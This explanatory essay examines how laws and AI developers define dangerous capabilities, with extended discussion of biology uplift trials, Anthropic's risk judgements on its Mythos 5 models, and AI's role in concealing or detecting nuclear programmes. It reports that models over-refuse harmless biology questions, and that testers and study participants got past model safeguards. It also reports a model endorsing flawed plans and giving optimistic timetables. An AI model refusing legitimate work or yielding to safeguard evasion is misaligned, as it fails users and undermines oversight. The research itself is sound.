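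The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) applies this definition and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's descriptions of the weapons and cyberattack risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the potential impact. These match two of Musheno's five changes: who can cause the harm and its scale. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces an incomplete list, so an evaluator could also consider concealment or reliability.

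The Code covers some cases that California's definition leaves out. The hospital attack could count under the Code even if a criminal directed it, provided the model enabled sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Harmful manipulation is on the EU list but has no counterpart in SB 53.

For each of the four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may also consider its propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For example, a company might set one tier at breaking into a simple simulated network in half of its attempts, and the next at doing the same to a well-defended network. If its model has reached only the first tier, the company has already committed to a definition of what would be more worrying.

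Signatories must also explain what safeguards each tier requires and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, and that judgment must include a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. But the Code doesn't supply the tiers or define an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could draw very different lines that are both measurable.

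"High-impact" also makes the definition depend on other models. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter explain that systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A capability could therefore stop meeting the definition as the most advanced models improve, even though it helps criminals as much as before. The Code applies similar reasoning to security. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of a model anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but the exemption doesn't address the danger from the downloadable one.

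### Why laws count training compute

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and count compute from later training of the same model toward it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the 10^26 threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110.

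Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know it early. The AI Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. They can therefore tell that a model will cross the threshold before anyone can test it. Compute is also a single number, while capability results depend on the test, the prompt and the tools. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a high threshold focuses attention on the developers most likely to produce new dangers.

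The relationship between compute and ability changes over time, however. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that needs 4 × 10^26 operations today could then be matched in three years by one that needs 5 × 10^25. The later model would fall below the American threshold but could do the same harm. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the European threshold and supplementing it with benchmarks.

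Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A model may perform much better if its user gives it more time to reason or connects it to better tools. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can pass on much of the large model's ability at a lower cost. New York's original text covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, but the current definition doesn't mention them.

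A specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute, which is presumably why the 2023 order set a threshold one thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's definition of a frontier model has no lower threshold for such models and requires "generality of output", so it would exclude a tool that only designs proteins, however much compute its developer used.

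The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then.

The EU can correct for models that its threshold wrongly includes or misses. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*). The American state laws make the 10^26 threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't get a model exempted by showing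 that it is harmless, and a model below the threshold isn't covered even if tests show that it could help a novice build a weapon.

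## Biology: what models add for novices and for experts

Biological weapons appear in almost every developer's thresholds and in all the laws above, usually because of the fear that a model could let someone with little training make a weapon that only specialists can make now. Such a model would let more people cause the harm, so it would be significantly dangerous under Musheno's definition. Researchers have looked for this effect in several ways, and it seems smaller when their methods are closer to real laboratory work.

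### What holds people back

An attacker needs knowledge, much of which is already in textbooks and published papers. They also need hands-on skill, including tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that a culture is unhealthy. Virologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), points out that making a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells. People learn why experiments fail mostly from their own failed attempts.

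The other constraints are materials, equipment and time. Governments and suppliers can control some materials regardless of what AI models can do. One example is the US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave tempered praise, according to news listed by Homeland Security Newswire in November 2026.

A language model can supply knowledge directly. It may also make up for some missing skill, for instance by suggesting from a photograph why an experiment failed. Its advice can save time, or waste it if the advice is wrong. But a model can't provide a laboratory. So a study that tests only knowledge measures the constraint that models are most likely to weaken.

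### Answering questions

Models now beat experts on many written tests of biology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models' answers to more than 280 open-ended biology questions with those of people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. The experts averaged 38%. Models first outscored them in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts.

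The institute also asked troubleshooting questions about how to fix experiments that had gone wrong. Experts averaged 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little above 80%. In mid-2025, models overtook experts for the first time on questions that included images, such as photographs of lab dishes and equipment readings. Other language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still working out how to check that this grading is reliable.

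The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, and to answer a typical one, a person must pick out every correct statement from a list. This format makes the test hard to pass by guessing and partly explains why leading virologists averaged only 22% on the portions they took. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

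These results describe a model working alone, but the concern is about a person using one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve difficult problems on a computer. Some could use several leading models of the time, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

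This is strong evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, but the comparison with experts is weaker. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than a typical novice.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, barely half of what newer models score unaided. Part of that gap is because the novices used older models. The rest may be because novices struggle to ask the right question, or to recognise the right answer when they get it.

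### Writing a plan

A protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to laboratory work than a test answer is. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write one for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

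Odds compare successes with failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one internet user in ten had written a feasible protocol, multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 4.7 would raise the success rate to about 34%. If half had, the rate would rise to about 82%. Either change is large, and even the bottom of the interval is a clear improvement.

The institute scores protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It then tested a selection of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scale, so "feasible" means more than that the text looks convincing. But a feasible protocol is one that somebody could carry out, and that person may not be its author. The study shows that models make lack of knowledge less of an obstacle for novices, but it leaves open whether that is the main obstacle.

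The institute also mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, so outside readers can't tell how many would have succeeded without a model. Motivated or able participants may have used the model more, which could explain the link between use and success even if the model made no difference.

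### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The models lacked the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than they are for ordinary users.

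The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

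The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is one person, so it is not evidence that models made people worse. The result is also far from the fourfold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks.

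The models seem to have helped with some of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It met that standard when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, but this meant the groups were no longer exactly as randomly assigned. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of people with models than without had got that far.

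After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing success, having no effect or considerably increasing it. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was slightly lower, at 1.32, so the 1.42 should not be multiplied across them.

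### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large average advantage at the bench. A fourfold or fivefold improvement at a typical task lies well outside the interval. The written tests were a poor forecast of what novices would achieve in a laboratory with those models. Experts and experienced forecasters also expected too much, though their error was smaller. Before the trial, they predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

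A doubling of novices' odds of success is well inside the interval, however, and the trial would probably have missed it. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Nine successes are also too few to show much about the most able people. An attacker is unlikely to be an average participant, and a model that turned one novice in fifty into a capable one would have produced only one or two extra successes among 77 people. The researchers looked for types of people who gained more, such as those with better reasoning scores or more experience of AI, and found none. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other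 tasks.

The completion rates alone don't show how many novices could build a weapon. The trial was easier than an attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to carry out the steps as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home, ask a friend or continue after eight weeks. The trial also didn't test whether novices could obtain restricted materials without attracting attention.

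Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks using only ordinary websites, which is worrying regardless of AI. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work may have taught these novices more tacit knowledge than reading a written answer.

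Drawing on their own laboratory experience, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills (*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*). If they are right, the baseline risk without a model is already higher than many people assume. This doesn't increase the uplift from a model and may reduce it, because a model adds less for people who could have learned the skills anyway.

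### Would newer models do better?

The models in the trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026. A more knowledgeable model could help much more if these models fell short because they gave bad advice, but it might add little if the participants lacked manual skill.

Hong and colleagues found signs of bad advice from the models, which often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong supplies to participants. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. They also lost faith in the models over the weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

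In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 were more accurate. For example, a newer model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong.

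This is a good reason not to use the trial as evidence about current models. Newer models have improved at something that held novices back, so a larger effect is plausible, but we don't know how large it would be. Better advice might get people past one difficult task only for them to fail at the next, and Rodriguez and colleagues checked the advice rather than watching new novices follow it. Only another laboratory trial with current models could measure the effect.

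Automation could also weaken the skill constraint. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical skill because the people who built the system have already put theirs into it. But staff still prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations covered only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show novices could do dangerous work this way. For now, someone who wanted to misuse such a laboratory would first have to get access to one.

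### Safeguards before proof

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, before Hong and colleagues published. Hindustan Times reports that the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic had some direct evidence from small trials in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in those trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. But earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight or ten participants, and models were already known to be strong at planning.

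One argument for adding safeguards early is that laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models. A company that waited for a trial of each model would always be applying safeguards to a model that people had been using for months. Researchers also can't ethically test whether novices can make a real weapon, which would be the most informative experiment. Adding safeguards early is also the safer mistake, because a company can later remove a filter it didn't need, whereas thousands of people could die if it leaves out one it did need.

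One argument against filtering biology questions is that it mostly affects people with good intentions, since far more people study biology to treat disease than to cause it. When a biology question triggers the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic admitted at the launch in June 2026 that these safeguards were stricter than would be ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad. If the filters slow down work on vaccines or diagnosis, the delay could also lead to deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the people who died because of it.

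A second objection is that every future model will meet the standard "we cannot rule it out." The written tests can't rule out danger, because good models pass them. The one large trial found no significant uplift but was too small to rule out a doubling. Anthropic now treats new models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, its level for help with known weapons, mainly because they are more capable than earlier models it already treated that way. On this reasoning, once one model is treated as having reached the threshold as a precaution, all more capable models will be too, whether or not anyone finds that novices benefit.

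Safeguards also have to work to justify their drawbacks, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but its expert testers needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably need much longer, so the better safeguards may still stop the novices they are meant to stop.

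On balance, the precaution seems justified for the strongest models, provided developers do what they say and narrow the filters as they learn which questions are harmless. It would be much easier to defend if they also said what evidence would lead them to relax it. Filters are not enough on their own. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, so access restrictions have to work alongside efforts to screen materials, detect misuse and prepare to respond.

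On the stricter reading of Musheno's "materially", however, a model has to improve the actor's chance of causing harm, and nobody has shown this for novices. The studies do show that models weaken the knowledge constraint, perhaps severely. A developer can reasonably make a precautionary classification and guard the model on that basis, while admitting that it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous in a novice's hands.

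### Viruses designed by a model

Unlike novices, experts already have the laboratory, the materials and the skill, so the evidence for them concerns whether AI can do something that the best specialists find hard.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (*Science*, August 2026), King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learn patterns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns from text. Designing a whole genome is hard because its parts have to work together and a single mutation can make it useless. Most earlier work had covered only individual genes or small groups of them.

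The researchers synthesised nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working viruses, according to the scientific information service CAS. A mixture of these viruses also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus on which the designs were based, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not. This could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

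About one design in twenty worked, so success depended on making and testing hundreds of them. The team, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, had specialised models, expertise in both computing and virology, money for synthesis and a laboratory to test the designs. Other well-equipped research groups could probably do something similar. A novice who downloaded the same models could generate sequences but would have no way to tell which ones worked.

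The result is also weak evidence about viruses that infect people. King and colleagues used a known virus, ΦX174, as a template, so the models didn't invent a virus from nothing. When the work was first released, King (2025) explained that the team chose bacteriophages partly because they are safe and feasible to test. A virus that causes a pandemic has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread from one person to another, and the study tested none of this. Testing hundreds of failed designs would also be far slower, more dangerous and harder to hide if the viruses could infect the people doing the tests.

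It's unclear how much the AI contributed. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on early versions of papers, praised the laboratory work but noted that the first version had no explicit baselines. If experts had made 300 variants of the same virus with older methods, some of those might have worked too. Without that comparison, the study shows what a team can do with the models but doesn't measure the uplift.

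So the study doesn't establish a dangerous capability in Musheno's sense, because no one has connected it to a credible pathway to harm. It does show that AI can design a working viral genome, so the difficulty of that step is no longer a reliable constraint. The models that did this work are specialised, so general-purpose chatbots can't be the only concern.

### Anthropic's judgements on Mythos 5

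In June 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which it releases to the general public only with added safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model had. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

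The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

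If generalists with a model can match specialists, a shortage of specialists no longer holds a team back, and that shortage is the constraint CB-2 describes. But there were only six teams, and all of them had the model, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for the slightly newer Mythos 5.1, the specialists did marginally better, though the graders still couldn't reliably tell which group had written which plans. The two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap a good deal, at least for written plans.

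In a separate trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, used Mythos 5 to work on catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing the weapon, where the physical constraints are. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model was good at combining and extending published work but rarely came up with anything experts considered new. It also had poor judgement: it went along with plans even when it had found flaws in them, and it gave optimistic timetables that reviewers repeatedly made it revise. Specialists are valuable largely because they stop a team from wasting a year on an idea that won't work. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was also limited because it couldn't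 test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

The September assessment also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic said it was modestly less confident in its assessment because the experts had tested an early version without safeguards, whose weaknesses may have been more pronounced than the final model's. Experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. Anthropic also reported that the model now almost never invented references but sometimes misdescribed what real papers had found. Only someone who knows the field is likely to notice such errors, so they are less likely to mislead experts than novices.

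Anthropic relied less on its automated tests in these decisions than it once did. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one virology task because its answers were shorter and left out details that earned marks. Anthropic also plans to retire another of the tests because it doubts that designs that pass would work biologically.

Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but Anthropic thinks it can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic therefore restricted the model's most advanced biological abilities to vetted users, which it had not done for weaker models that reached only CB-1. It also thinks a highly capable state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe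 from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

### Does help to experts count?

If these judgements are right, Mythos 5 makes some experts faster and more likely to succeed, even if it doesn't enable any novice to make a weapon. Musheno's definition covers this, because a substantial gain in speed or reliability is enough even when no new actor gets access. Under this definition, a model can therefore be significantly dangerous and still fall below CB-2, which requires that the model replace a scarce specialist.

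It is harder to say whether the improvement is "substantial". The graders' average for the rice exercise implies that planning would take two working days instead of 72. If a weapons project took three years, or roughly 750 working days, that saving would shorten it by less than 10%. The saving would matter more if it let the team try many more ideas, and less if the team spent most of its time waiting for experiments. Reliability probably matters more than speed, because a team that would otherwise have failed causes harm that would not have happened.

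Novices are dangerous mainly because there are so many of them. There are few experts, and fewer still who want to kill people, but an expert team may be aiming at a weapon that does far more damage than anything a novice could make. The team has also already overcome most of the other constraints. A modest increase in its chance of success could therefore add more expected harm than a large increase for novices who would still fail at a later step.

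It can also be unclear whether a model has enabled a new actor or helped an existing one. Suppose a private group has money, a laboratory and several capable biologists, but can't recruit the one specialist its project needs. If evaluators class its members as experts, they will conclude that the model only helped people who could already attempt the project. But without the specialist the group had almost no chance of succeeding, and the model gave it one. A state that already employs such specialists would gain only time from the same model. Evaluators therefore need to describe the team and what it lacks, because "expert" could describe both the group and the state.

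An evaluator could measure this by giving comparable expert teams a harmless project of similar difficulty, letting only some teams use the model, and following them all to the end of the laboratory work. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and there may not be enough suitable experts. Nobody has run one yet, so the claim that models substantially help experts rests on short exercises, expert ratings and designs that nobody has built.

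## Nuclear weapons: physical barriers and concealment

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. A better explanation wouldn't give a private person this material, so there is little doubt that something other than a lack of knowledge stops novices. This is less certain for biological weapons.

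Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, drawing on interviews with 32 specialists. They describe getting enough fissile material as the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. Uranium is abundant in the Earth's crust, but only about 0.7% of it is the fissile isotope, and separating that isotope requires specialised industrial equipment. Musheno's CSIS article also lists precision manufacturing, specialised facilities and state authority among the things AI can't give an ordinary user.

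State authority matters because a government can pay for a project for a decade and build much of what it needs openly, as part of a civilian power programme. A private person would have to hide every purchase from the police. Even if a model answered every physics question this person asked, their chance of success would still be practically zero. On the stricter reading of "materially", the model's nuclear knowledge isn't dangerous in their hands.

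This conclusion depends on governments guarding the fissile material they already have, since a group that stole some would be past the hardest step. It also doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material.

### States that have most of the ladder already

A government with reactors, nuclear scientists and an advanced industry has a very different path to a nuclear weapon. Nine states have built nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog count roughly ten other technologically advanced states that know the complete nuclear fuel cycle, from preparing uranium to handling spent fuel, but haven't built weapons.

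Allison and Herzog argue that AI may soon replace some of the skilled staff that a state would need to design a bomb and hide the work. They think a model could pass on know-how that once required experienced people and help with decisions about enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. A state that also had advanced manufacturing might make parts that it would otherwise have to buy abroad, where export controls apply. They don't expect the lack of a market for bomb-making software to slow this, because developers train general models to be good at all of science, and the models gain nuclear skills as a by-product.

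This argument rests on trends in technology. Nobody has compared weapons engineers who have a model with those who don't. The laboratory trial in biology is a reason for caution, because good written answers there led to little measurable improvement in lab work.

Allison and Herzog also discuss an opposing view from Montgomery, another scholar, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. In the past, complexity, the need for tacit knowledge and weak institutions hindered this. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because it is already in general use, so states are likely to have people skilled with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations.

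The comparison is limited because a drone racer already has much of the skill a military drone pilot needs, while a skilled chatbot user has almost none of the skill needed to run an enrichment plant. Montgomery's objection therefore seems strong for work in plants but weaker for design and analysis on computers.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to the article. The Society for Risk Analysis gave it a Best Paper award for 2025, according to CNS (2025), a research centre where Herzog works. The award shows that specialists valued the analysis, but it doesn't test the claims.

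### What a state gains by hiding

A state that wants a bomb has to finish it before anyone stops it. Other governments that discover the program may respond with sanctions or force, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The risk of detection is therefore a constraint in its own right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, relies on this constraint. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the safeguards department's mission as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection".

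AI could weaken this constraint even if the weapon became no easier to build. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state needs eight years to produce its material, with a 15% chance of discovery each year, and then two years to make the weapon, with a 2% chance each year. It has about a 26% chance of finishing unnoticed. If AI let the state do the same work with fewer people, purchases and buildings, and this halved the yearly chance of discovery while it was producing material, the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to about 51%. Halving the time needed to produce the material would instead raise it to about 50%.

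But halving the time needed to make the weapon raises it only to 27%. Allison and Herzog explain that producing fissile material gives off detectable emissions or requires large facilities, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories, so monitors have long concentrated on the material. AI seems best suited to design and calculation, which monitors already struggle to see, so its help there would add little concealment. To make a large difference, AI would have to shrink or speed up the production of material.

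Some of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worry that AI and advanced manufacturing together could make secret enrichment easier. Better technology has already made enrichment less visible, and a small weapons programme needs far less capacity than a civilian power programme. However, these worries are individual opinions rather than a consensus or experimental results, and the interviewees also emphasised how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

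Other governments also have to discover the programme early enough to act. If they need two years to agree on a response and the state needs only one more year to finish, discovery comes too late. A shorter programme can therefore weaken the constraint even if the chance of eventual discovery stays the same.

Better odds of escaping detection could also change a state's strategy. Allison and Herzog distinguish between hedging (building up legal civilian capabilities while putting off the decision to make a weapon), hiding (pursuing a weapon secretly), and sprinting (racing for one openly). A government that now hedges because it expects a secret program to be caught might start to hide. In the formula for expected harm, better concealment would then raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

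OpenAI's description of nuclear and radiological capability, one of its research categories, covers a model that could enable a nuclear threat, or significantly speed up its development or access to it, "while remaining undetected". Read literally, this excludes a model that helps a state build a weapon quickly and openly. A model that helped only with concealment could still qualify, because it might enable a secret programme that would otherwise have failed. OpenAI doesn't specify who must be unaware, such as inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies or OpenAI itself. This ambiguity matters little so far, because the category has no High or Critical threshold, but OpenAI would need to resolve it before setting one.

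### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog turn their argument into a simple mathematical model. They give the tools that help a state hide a score, P, which starts at 20, and the tools that help others detect it a score, D, which starts at 50. The difference between the two, P − D, determines the chance that a secret programme escapes detection. They then calculate:

Expected undetected attempts = sum over time of (rate of attempts × chance of escaping detection)

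The rate of attempts starts at 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Allison and Herzog expect commercial technology to improve the hiding tools smoothly and quickly until physical limits slow progress. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the 1991 discovery that they had largely missed Iraq's secret programme.

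The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. In the last two columns, a large advantage for hiders also leads more states to try.

| Early growth of hiding tools | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double about every 3 years | 16% | Near 0% | 16% | Near 0% |
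| Double every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Double every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if concealment tools improve at a moderate pace. If the tools improve very quickly, they think governments would also have to control the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

They present the calculation as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the results depend heavily on numbers they had to choose. P can rise to 120, but D never gets above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with large ones. Hiding therefore eventually overtakes detection at every growth rate, unless someone upgrades detection further. In the most reassuring case, with slow growth and large upgrades, their formula puts P at about 80 in year ten, just below D at 82, so the risk is near zero partly because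 the calculation stops that year.

In the formula, the switch from detection to concealment is also very sharp. With ordinary detectors, the chance of detection falls from 98% when hiders are ten points behind to 12% when they are ten points ahead. No one has measured the real relationship, and the points have no unit of measurement.

The calculation also treats every undetected attempt as a success, so it leaves out whether the state can build the weapon. This is useful for studying concealment separately, but the 76% in the table isn't the chance of a tenth nuclear-armed state. Finally, Allison and Herzog support their rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes uncovered since 1991, including those in Iran and Syria, but this count omits any programme that stayed secret.

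### AI on the inspectors' side

Inspectors can use AI too. The IAEA applies machine learning to satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop, says AI already helps staff review surveillance footage and pick out relevant public information. This saves analysts time, so they can look at more places. But the summary cautions that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state, and that AI may also be used in enrichment and reprocessing.

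Finding an undeclared site is harder than watching a declared one. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) built one of their datasets from images of well-known nuclear complexes. This is sensible because nobody has a collection of images of secret sites, but software trained on known complexes may miss one that a state has disguised. The Oak Ridge report also warns that someone could use AI to manipulate satellite images.

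Money also limits detection. The IAEA wants to use radar and heat-sensing satellites more and has started a programme to use AI in verification. Its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but the agency increasingly depends on voluntary contributions to develop new capabilities. This fits Allison and Herzog's expectation that detection will improve more slowly than commercial AI.

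Recent events in Iran suggest that inspectors are often limited by access rather than analysis. In early 2026, the IAEA used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, and activity at two enrichment sites. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency couldn't confirm the purpose of the activity at the enrichment sites without access to them. Better software might have counted the vehicles faster, but it couldn't have shown what was happening underground.

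Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its annual conference that by September the agency had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that he also said the agency had lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. By contrast, he credited Syria's transparency and cooperation with resolving old questions about its nuclear activities.

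How much a state can hide without AI depends a great deal on politics. A state that bars inspectors already has much of the secrecy AI might offer, so a model may add less there than in a country inspectors visit regularly.

### How to look for evidence

Researchers cannot count secret programmes that stay secret. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) explains that even the IAEA's highest level of assurance is that it has found "no indication" of undeclared material or activities. That caution is justified, because inspectors would also find no indication of a perfectly hidden programme.

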